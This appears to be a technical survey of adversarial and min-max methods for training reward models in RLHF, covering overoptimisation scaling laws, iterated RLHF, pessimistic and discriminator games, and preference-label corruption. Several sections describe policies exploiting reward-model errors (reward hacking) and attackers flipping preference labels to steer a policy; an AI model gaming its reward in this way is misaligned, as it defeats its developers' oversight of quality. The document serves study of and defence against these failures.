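# Adversarial and min-max methods for learning reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

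## How reward models are trained and why policies exploit them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good response. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. Researchers call the language model the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here each action is a whole response, so the policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x.

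A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes errors. A policy trained against it tends to exploit those errors, because training reinforces high-scoring responses whether or not the scores are accurate. Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model first, then holds it fixed while optimising the policy. Adversarial and min-max methods change how the reward model is trained or chosen by optimising it and the policy against each other.

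### The pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the best-known version of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to produce its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by supervised learning, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine gave 36 pairwise comparisons. The developers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, a language model with 6 billion parameters whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number. Finally, they adjusted the policy with a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to raise that number on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

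*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that it is often much easier to judge two answers than to write an ideal one. In its example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the person preferred this second answer. The record used for training contains the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, which might have been accuracy, caution or length. The choices are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

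### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into choice probabilities. It assumes that a person prefers y to y' with probability

P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores one response 1.5 and the other 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose the first response 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would give 95%, and equal scores would give 50%.

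Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If y_w is the response that won a comparison and y_l the one that lost, the preference loss is

L(r) = −E[ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) ],

averaged over the labelled comparisons. In the example above, the pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the person did choose the first response and 1.31 if the person chose the other.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers have to pick a zero point. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero.

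The loss also depends only on the responses in the comparisons, so two reward models that agree on every labelled pair have the same loss even if they differ greatly on other responses. The reward model's output for those other responses depends on how the network generalises, which usually works well for responses similar to the labelled ones. The labelled responses mostly come from the policy produced by supervised fine-tuning.

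### The KL penalty

This is why developers rarely maximise the score alone. They use the fine-tuned model as a reference policy, π_ref, and choose the policy that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those responses. A response that the policy has made ten times as probable as before costs about 2.3β. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those in the reward model's training data. The problem has an exact solution on paper, though PPO only approximates it.

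The penalty slows the policy's drift away from the labelled responses but does not stop it. Every update makes high-scoring responses more probable, so the policy cannot improve without some drift.

### Why the score and the quality come apart

Part of the problem is statistical, because selecting responses with high scores also selects for noise that raised those scores. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the general formula, in which the share of the gain that is real equals the variance of the quality divided by the total variance. This effect explains why true quality improves less than the score, but not why quality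 would fall, since under these assumptions a higher score still means a better response on average.

For quality to fall as the reward model's score rises, the relation between the two has to change during optimisation. The usual example is length. If longer answers are better throughout the labelled data, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and the policy then lengthens its answers past the point where that helps. Stiennon and colleagues measured such a bias in their summarisation reward model. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Policies find such errors by accident in ordinary training, and researchers can also train a policy solely to find them.

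More data of the same kind may not fix this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats the problem as a distribution shift between the starting policy's responses and those of later policies. If no reward model of the chosen size and form matches human judgement everywhere, the one that best fits responses from the starting policy is generally not the one that best fits responses from a later policy. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy would then give the wrong reward model for the later stages of training.

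Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels partway through training, giving more weight to comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. They also measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 63% to 74%. The evidence supports their diagnosis better than their remedy. The weights varied so much that the method raises them to the power 0.001, which makes them nearly equal, and in a single-run ablation the change to the KL penalty alone accounted for well over half of the gain.

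### Measuring overoptimisation

Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the learned reward rises while true quality falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this by training policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asking human labellers to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

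Human labels are too expensive for measuring the effect of optimisation at every stage, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. They optimised with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the smaller model scores highest.

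The gold score rose and then fell under both. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are the curve's coefficients, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted it on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

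Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score, while reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the run sooner but did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues thought this result might depend on their settings. They also considered their models, which were of the GPT-3 generation, too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

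*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. The paper argues that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and that nothing is known about the quality of any others. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ_q, the best of N responses lies no more than about σ_q√(2 log N) above the average. Because N is at most 2M here, the maximum gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of M, and a larger KL budget cannot raise it.

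They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. When the labels were free of noise, the predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best attainable gain. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference policy and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning.

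### Repeated rounds of labelling

All those comparisons came from the reference policy. The alternative is to collect comparisons of the trained policy's responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) calls this iterated online RLHF: train the best policy available, have crowd-workers compare its responses, add the new comparisons to the old ones, and retrain the reward model and the policy. This is now common practice, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), production pipelines rarely consist of a single pass.

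Gao and colleagues had predicted a modest benefit from using a fresh reward model in each round. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k rounds, the final gold score rises by βd log k under their formula, so each further round adds less than the one before.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured overoptimisation over four rounds of training, each with new comparisons on 1,000 instructions. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the preference labels in place of human labellers. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. The gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell sharply, to below zero, once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same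 distance. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

The reward model's training data and the policy's starting point both mattered a good deal. Training the reward model on comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But fresh comparisons also help in their own right, since a reward model trained only on the latest round did clearly better than the first-round model with no more data. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the most reliable option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

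These are small models with a simulated labeller, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere, but the pattern is still informative. Retraining helps because it corrects the reward model on the responses the policy has moved towards, and each correction requires another round of labels.

### Min-max problems

Iterated RLHF alternates between two opposed steps. Training the policy raises its score under the reward model, and retraining the reward model on new labels then lowers the score where it was too high. A min-max problem expresses this kind of opposition as a single objective. Let J(π, r) be the average score of policy π under reward model r. One player chooses π to maximize J, and the other chooses r from a permitted set to minimize it.

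As a minimal example, suppose the policy can answer either briefly or at length, and two reward models, r₁ and r₂, fit the comparisons equally well. The entries are the values of J.

| | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 3 | 1 |
| Long | 0 | 2 |

If the policy is chosen first, the other player responds with the reward model that gives it the lowest score. A brief answer then scores 1 under r₂ and a long one scores 0 under r₁, so the policy should be brief and J is 1. This calculation is written max over π, min over r, and finding the worst reward model for each fixed policy is the inner problem. If the reward model is chosen first, the policy can score 3 under r₁ by answering briefly or 2 under r₂ by answering at length. The other player therefore picks r₂, and J is 2. Moving second is never a disadvantage, and here it raises the policy's score by one point.

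A saddle point is a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. The table has none, because in every cell one of the players would gain by switching. If a long answer scored 0.5 under r₂ instead of 2, a brief answer and r₂ would form a saddle point, and J would be 1 whichever player chose first.

The original table also has a saddle point if the players can mix strategies. If the policy answers briefly half the time and the reward is one quarter r₁ plus three quarters r₂, J is 1.5 and neither player can improve on it alone. Mixing is natural here because a policy is already a probability distribution, and reward models can be averaged. Since the preference loss is convex in the scores, the average of two reward models that fit the comparisons equally well fits them at least as well as either.

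For functions that are convex for the minimising player and concave for the maximising one, the order in which the players move makes no difference under mild conditions. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, stress that this guarantee fails for general functions, which include the usual neural network objectives as functions of the weights, so the problem must specify who moves first. Ordinary RLHF trains the reward model first and the policy second, which gives the policy the advantage of optimising against a fixed reward model.

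### An early proposal

Before RLHF was in use for language models, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a learning system has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, which is normally static and cannot respond. They proposed making the reward function an agent too, so that it could search for situations that the system rates highly and a human labels as bad. They compared this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The checking agent would have to be "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks, but they did not say how to ensure that.

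## Three games between a policy and a reward model

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes an agent that searches for overrated situations and compares this to generative adversarial networks, but the two are different games. The agent needs a human to say which ratings are wrong, while a network that learns to tell generated images from real ones needs only the real images. In another common game, the reward model scores the policy as low as the preference data allow. Researchers call all three games adversarial or min-max, but they have different objectives and need different data.

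In each game, one player controls the policy π, which sets the probability of every response, and the other controls the reward model r. As before, J(π, r) is the average score of π under r. Most methods also give the policy a KL penalty, which the first formulas below omit.

### The discrimination game

Let J(demo, r) be the average score that r gives to a set of demonstrations, meaning responses that the developers take as good without comparing them to others. The objective is

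min over r, max over π: J(π, r) − J(demo, r).

The policy's payoff is the average score that the reward model r gives its responses, since the demonstrations' score does not depend on the policy. The reward model's payoff is the margin by which the demonstrations outscore those responses, so it acts as a discriminator. The policy closes the margin by producing responses that r scores as highly as the demonstrations. Training requires no human comparisons between responses.

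The reward model needs a constraint, because otherwise it could increase the margin without limit by scaling up all its scores. Wasserstein GANs, a variant of generative adversarial networks, limit how fast the score can change between similar inputs. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) instead requires the reward model to predict a set of labelled comparisons well.

### The pessimism game

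Here the comparisons are the main restraint. Let R be the set of reward models whose preference loss is close to the lowest attainable, and let J(base, r) be the average score of some fixed baseline policy. The objective is

max over π, min over r in R: J(π, r) − J(base, r).

The policy again maximizes its score. The reward model minimizes the policy's score relative to the baseline, but only as far as the comparisons allow. If there were no baseline, the reward model could lower every score by the same amount without changing the preference loss. The earlier example of brief and long answers, in which two reward models fit the data equally well, was a small case of this game without a baseline.

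### The error game

The discrimination and pessimism games are zero-sum in the score: what one player gains in score, the other loses. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a game that is zero-sum in the error. They developed it for learned simulators of physical environments, whose mistakes a policy can exploit in much the same way, and then applied it to reward models. If r* is the true reward, the objective is

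min over r, max over π: |J(π, r*) − J(π, r)|.

The policy's objective is to maximize the reward model r's scoring error on the policy's responses, and r's objective is to be accurate. A policy that produces terrible responses gains nothing if r scores them correctly. The two rewards also need a common zero point.

Nobody can compute this objective, because r* is unknown, so each method needs a substitute for it. Dann and colleagues use human labels, and interpret iterated RLHF as this game, with the policy finding the reward model's errors and people correcting them. This interpretation is loose, because an ordinary policy maximises its score rather than the reward model's error. It therefore tends to find overrated responses with high scores and has no reason to look for underrated ones.

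*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a second reward model as the substitute. An adversarial policy receives the reward r₁(x, y) − λr₂(x, y), where r₁ is the reward model under attack, r₂ is the second reward model and λ is usually above 1. The policy gets a lower reward if r₁ doesn't score the response above its average for the supervised model's responses. Training therefore pushes the policy towards responses that r₁ rates highly and r₂ rates poorly, which the researchers add to r₁'s training data as rejected responses. The policy gets little reward for finding errors that both reward models share.

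*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on labels that it produces itself. The reward model predicts its average score for each prompt, then labels the policy's responses above that average as good and those below it as bad, leaving out those too close to the average. The reward model minimises its loss on these labels, and in the formal objective the policy maximises it. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. The method has the form of the error game, but its loss measures inconsistency with the reward model's own scores, so a response that the model confidently overrates is still labelled good. Wang and colleagues also prove that ordinary reward maximisation raises this loss, but the proof assumes, among other conditions, that the policy is already exposing the reward model's errors.

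### How the games treat the same response

Suppose the policy starts to produce an excellent kind of response that is not in the data. In the discrimination game, its score falls because it comes from the policy and is absent from the demonstrations. In the pessimism game, its score also falls, because no comparison in the data prevents the reward model from lowering it. In the error game, people label the response, and its score stays high.

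Now suppose people have often preferred responses of this kind in comparisons, but the demonstrations include none. A pessimistic reward model has to keep their scores high to fit the comparisons, but a discriminator trained only on demonstrations still lowers them.

### A case on the border

The difference is harder to see when a method uses both demonstrations and comparisons. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* does so. It starts from the discrimination game and adds two constraints, one on the policy's divergence from the reference policy and one on the divergence between human preference probabilities and those that r implies. The second divergence equals the preference loss L(r) minus a constant. With both constraints written as penalties, the objective becomes

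min over r, max over π: J(π, r) − J(demo, r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β₂ L(r).

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from pessimism. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization, has the objective

min over r, max over π: η[ J(π, r) − J(base, r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r).

Dividing by η gives the previous formula, with β₂ = 1/η and the baseline in place of the demonstrations.

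The weight η determines which game the expression resembles. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. People prefer A 73% of the time, and the baseline always answers B. Without the KL penalty, the objective is ηpg + L(g), where p is the probability that the policy answers A and g is the score of A minus the score of B. The reward model minimises this objective by choosing g so that σ(g) = 0.73 − ηp. The policy does best at p = 0.23/η, capped at 1.

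When η is below 0.23, the comparisons dominate and the policy always answers A, which is better than the baseline. The policy answers A half the time at η = 0.46 and only 10% of the time at η = 2.3. As η grows further, the policy ends up copying the baseline, as it would if B were a demonstration and there were no comparisons.

A pessimistic method can use a mediocre baseline because comparisons that cover both the policy's responses and the baseline's determine the difference between their scores, and the baseline only sets the zero point. Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires the data to cover both the baseline and the policy that theirs is meant to match, but it doesn't require the baseline to be good. In their theory, η shrinks in proportion to 1/√N as the number of comparisons N grows. A discriminator is not protected from mediocre demonstrations in the same way, because its demonstrations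 define what counts as good.

In practice, even the baselines are similar. Liu and colleagues use the preferred response from each labelled comparison, which needs no extra data. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* uses new answers to 20,000 queries, collected from GPT-4, a stronger model.

The training procedures differ more. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* alternates between updating a separate reward model and updating the policy, sampling new responses from the policy each time. For stability, it replaces the margin in the reward model's objective with a Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y_demo) − r(x, y)). This loss flattens once the demonstration scores well above the policy's response, so widening the margin further reduces the loss very little. The policy's objective still uses the plain score, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum.

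Liu and colleagues remove the alternation. They begin with the max-min order and prove that it gives the same policy as the min-max order under conditions that hold, for instance, if the set of reward models is convex and compact. They then solve for the policy exactly, which leaves a single loss to minimise on fixed data, with no separate reward model.

Methods with the same min-max formula can therefore define different games, depending on whether the baseline is good enough to imitate and how tightly the comparisons constrain the reward model.

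### The worst-off group of annotators

Some methods with similar names address different problems. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) addresses disagreement among labelers. A single reward model trained on pooled labels learns the average of the labeler groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. The paper proves a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks.

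The remedy is to learn a reward model r_u for each group u and solve

max over π, min over u: J(π, r_u) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

If the groups are unknown, an algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best fits their choices, refits each reward model to the choices of its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps. The reward models then stay fixed during policy training. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the policy using that group's reward model.

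MaxMin-RLHF resembles the pessimism game with a short list of permitted reward models, except that each reward model can be correct for its own group. More data therefore do not shorten the list, whereas in the pessimism game the reward models are competing guesses about one set of preferences, and more comparisons rule some of them out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accordingly places MaxMin-RLHF among ways of aggregating people's preferences.

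The experiments show more clearly that a single reward model can fail a minority group than that MaxMin training helps. GPT-4 played annotators from two groups with different tastes. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42% when the first group was ten times larger. On the same pair of groups, the MaxMin policy beat the original 7-billion-parameter model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A policy trained on a single reward model with the ten-to-one split won 55% and 45%. But the MaxMin policy's annotators were evenly split, so the fairer comparison is with a policy trained on a single reward model with an even split, which won 56% and 52%. The test had only 50 prompts.

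Raising the minimum also guarantees little to any group that is not the worst off. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) instead compares what each group gets with the best fixed mix of responses for that group. Its policy can answer differently depending on the user's groups, and it guarantees every group a certain fraction of its own best result. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the best fixed option for the worst-served group was on average 1.08 times as good as what the policy gave it, compared with 1.28 times for a method that ignored groups.

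### Corrupted labels

Work on corrupted labels also involves an adversary, but this adversary is a third party that tampers with the preference data. None of the three games is designed to protect against such tampering. A pessimistic reward model, for example, is still trained to fit the false labels along with the true ones.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each comparison i its own offset δᵢ, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + δᵢ). They fit the reward model and the offsets together to minimise the preference loss plus a penalty λ|δᵢ| for each comparison. Because both minimise the same objective, the method is not a min-max game. Most offsets stay at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the reward model, its offset limits the gradient of the loss with respect to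 the score gap to λ in size, where it could otherwise approach 1. They prove that the method recovers the true reward in a setting with finitely many prompts and responses, if the corrupted share of the labels tends to zero as the data grow.

Other work assumes a more capable attacker. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker sees each true label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip only a fixed number of labels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), the attacker can alter a fixed fraction of the data in any way.

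*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who flips up to K labels, not at random but to steer the policy towards a chosen target. The defence applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features, up to a normalising constant, then flipping a label shifts the training gradient by an amount that depends only on how far the two responses' features differ. Developers can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do and discard the K comparisons where it is greatest, whether or not anyone has flipped them.

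The resulting bound holds for every attack on at most K labels. It has one term for the flipped labels that remain and another for the bias from discarding good data. This bias can be large because the discarded pairs are those whose responses differ most. Language models do not satisfy the linearity assumption in general, and the experiments without this assumption used only small policies.

### Adversarial prompts and games between policies

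An adversarial prompt is an input written to make a trained model misbehave. The attacker controls the prompt x, whereas in the three games above the prompts come from a fixed source and the policy player controls the responses. Older attacks on text classifiers slightly change an existing input, for example by replacing words with synonyms, while the adversarial policy in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* writes whole new responses.

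In Nash learning from human feedback, both players are policies. Each answers the same prompt, and its payoff depends on how often people prefer its response to the other's. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this game needs no scalar reward, so it allows circular preferences, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out.

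## The reward model as a judge between good answers and the policy's own

The discrimination game comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two neural networks against each other. One, the generator, turns random noise into images. The other, the discriminator D, receives an image and estimates the probability that it is real. Their shared objective is

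min over the generator, max over D: E_real[ log D(x) ] + E_generated[ log(1 − D(x)) ].

The discriminator raises this value by outputting numbers near 1 for real images and near 0 for generated ones. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator scores near 1. In the language-model version, a policy replaces the generator, demonstrations replace the real images, and the discriminator's output becomes the policy's reward.

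### What the discriminator learns

Fix the policy and a prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that a demonstration is the response y. This response contributes

p(y) log D(y) + π(y) log(1 − D(y))

to the objective. The derivative with respect to D(y) is p(y)/D(y) − π(y)/(1 − D(y)), which is zero at

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + π(y)).

If a response is four times as common among the demonstrations as among the policy's responses, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.8 for it. The logit of this output, meaning the logarithm of the odds, is

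log( D(y) / (1 − D(y)) ) = log( p(y) / π(y) ).

This quantity is a log density ratio, so as a reward it measures how much more often a response occurs among the demonstrations than among the policy's own responses.

Language-model versions often train the discriminator with the Bradley–Terry loss instead, on pairs that contain one demonstration and one policy response to the same prompt. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score is again the log density ratio. Take two responses, i and j. Response i is the demonstration and j the policy's response with probability p(i)π(j), and the roles are reversed with probability p(j)π(i). The loss is lowest when σ(r(i) − r(j)) equals the share of these pairs in which i is the demonstration, which gives

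r(i) − r(j) = log( p(i)/π(i) ) − log( p(j)/π(j) ).

The reward r(y) = log(p(y)/π(y)) satisfies this for every pair and is unique up to a constant for each prompt. The proof assumes finitely many responses, each with positive probability under both distributions.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the result with two possible responses, A and B. A makes up 80% of the demonstrations, but the policy initially produces it only 20% of the time. The table shows how the best discriminator changes as the policy changes.

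| Policy's probability of A | D(A) | D(B) | Reward for A minus reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.67 | −0.81 |

At first the reward is much higher for A. The advantage shrinks as the policy produces A more often, and it vanishes at 80%, where the policy matches the demonstrations. Beyond that point the reward is higher for B, even if B is the worse answer, because the game trains the policy to match the whole mix of demonstrations, including the weaker ones. Goodfellow and colleagues proved the general result that, against the best discriminator, the generator's objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

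The reward in each row is also correct only for that row's policy. If developers froze the discriminator from the first row, it would keep favouring A by 2.77, and without a KL penalty the policy would end up producing only A.

The signal can also fail at the start of training. A poor generator's images are so easy to recognise as fake that D is close to 0 on all of them. In that range log(1 − D) is nearly flat, so the generator learns little from it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to maximise log D, which has the same fixed point but much stronger gradients early on.

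### From images to imitation

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, applied the game to control tasks such as making a simulated humanoid walk. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to imitate an expert, is supervised learning on the expert's recorded actions. Its errors compound because a small mistake can take the policy into a situation the recordings do not cover. Inverse reinforcement learning reduces this problem by inferring a cost function that explains the expert's behaviour, but many of its algorithms repeat a full reinforcement-learning run for each cost function they try.

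Ho and Ermon proved that the second approach has a simpler description. If the cost function can take any form, inferring it and then training a policy on it produces a policy with the same occupancy measure as the expert, meaning that it visits each state and takes each action there equally often. They therefore trained the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, by looking for a saddle point of

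E_π[ log D(s, a) ] + E_expert[ log(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π),

where s is a state, a is an action and H(π) is the entropy, or randomness, of the policy. Here D is the probability that the policy, rather than the expert, took the action, so the policy minimises the expression and the discriminator maximises it. With the best discriminator, the first two terms equal a Jensen–Shannon divergence up to a constant. If a whole response counts as one action, the occupancy measure is simply the distribution of responses to each prompt, and the derivation above applies unchanged.

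They tested the method on nine simulated tasks, using demonstrations from experts they had trained on the true cost function. On the harder physics tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the humanoid it matched the expert, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. The adversarial method needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert had taken.

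The textbook *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that this method does not recover a reward function, and the table shows why. A discriminator that has reached 0.5 everywhere cannot train another policy. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way round this, which builds the policy's known probabilities into the discriminator:

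D(y) = e^(R(y))/Z / ( e^(R(y))/Z + π(y) ),

where Z is a normalising constant. The logit is now R(y) − log Z − log π(y). At the optimum it has to equal log p(y) − log π(y), so R(y) is log p(y) plus a constant, which stays informative after the policy has caught up. Several methods that learn from demonstrations alone build on this idea.

### Adding human comparisons

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* instead keeps the reward informative with human comparisons, by adding the preference loss L(r) to the discrimination game. That loss alone would not stop the margin between demonstrations and policy responses from growing on responses that the comparisons do not cover. With the Bradley–Terry loss that the researchers use in place of the plain margin, written L_adv(r), the reward model minimises

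L_adv(r) + β₂ L(r).

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* reports that β₂ has to be fairly large to prevent overfitting to the demonstrations. Its code gives L_adv a weight of 0.1 relative to the preference loss.

The preference loss also changes where the game ends. Suppose people in the earlier example prefer A to B 73% of the time, and the adversarial pairs have a tenth of the comparisons' weight. The comparisons alone would give a best reward gap of 0.99. Adding the adversarial pairs changes it to 1.06 when the policy produces A 20% of the time, and to 0.96 once the policy matches the demonstrations, so the gap no longer vanishes when they match. The adversarial pairs barely affect the gap because the comparisons already cover both responses, but they matter more for responses that nobody has compared.

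Training alternates between the two models, one epoch at a time:

1. The current policy generates four responses to each prompt in the reward model's training set. Each response forms a pair with the demonstration for that prompt, and a new reward model trains on these pairs and the human comparisons.
2. With the reward model fixed, the policy generates four responses to each prompt in a separate set. The reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the scored responses.

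The second step can use any method that accepts scores. The researchers found PPO too slow for their hardware and tried three alternatives. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on its highest-scoring response to each prompt. RRHF uses a ranking loss that makes higher-scoring responses more probable than lower-scoring ones. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

### The 2023 experiments

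The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models current in 2023. The policies were Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, and a version of LLaMA-2 that the researchers trained on the same data. The comparisons came from Bai and colleagues' dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The researchers assigned 20,000 queries to the reward model and 66,000 to the policy, using only the prompts from the second group.

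The researchers asked GPT-4 for demonstrations for the 20,000 reward-model queries. Many of these queries ask for something harmful, and about 5,000 requests failed because they broke OpenAI's content rules. The researchers filled those gaps with stock refusals chosen at random. For another 1,700 queries that still had no answer, they used the better response from the original dataset. If these groups do not overlap, about a third of the demonstrations did not come from GPT-4.

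The next table gives each reward model's accuracy on about 4,700 held-out human comparisons. The calibration error is the average gap between the probability a reward model predicts for a choice and how often people make that choice.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons only (baseline) | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
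| Adversarial, round 3 | 67.56% | 0.031 |
| Extra training without the demonstration pairs | 63.53% | 0.041 |
| Plain margin in place of the Bradley–Terry loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| No preference loss | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Continued from the previous reward model, round 1 | 64.17% | 0.057 |
| Continued, round 2 | 63.61% | 0.087 |
| Continued, round 3 | 64.23% | 0.093 |

Accuracy rose by 4.5 points over three rounds, although calibration was worse than the baseline's throughout. A reward model trained on human comparisons for all 86,000 queries reached 72.34% accuracy. The adversarial method achieved about half that model's gain with roughly a quarter of the human comparisons.

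The policies improved as well. GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the LLaMA-2-based starting model. With DPO, the policy's win rate rose from 68.86% under the baseline reward model to 74.22% under the adversarial one. Its loss rate hardly changed (14.90% and 14.87%), so almost all of the extra wins replaced ties. RRHF's win rate rose from 62.77% to 69.64%, while rejection sampling's rose by less than a percentage point. GPT-4 had also written most of the demonstrations, so a reward model that had learned its style would help a policy in this test. People who judged answers to 100 of the queries also favoured the adversarial versions.

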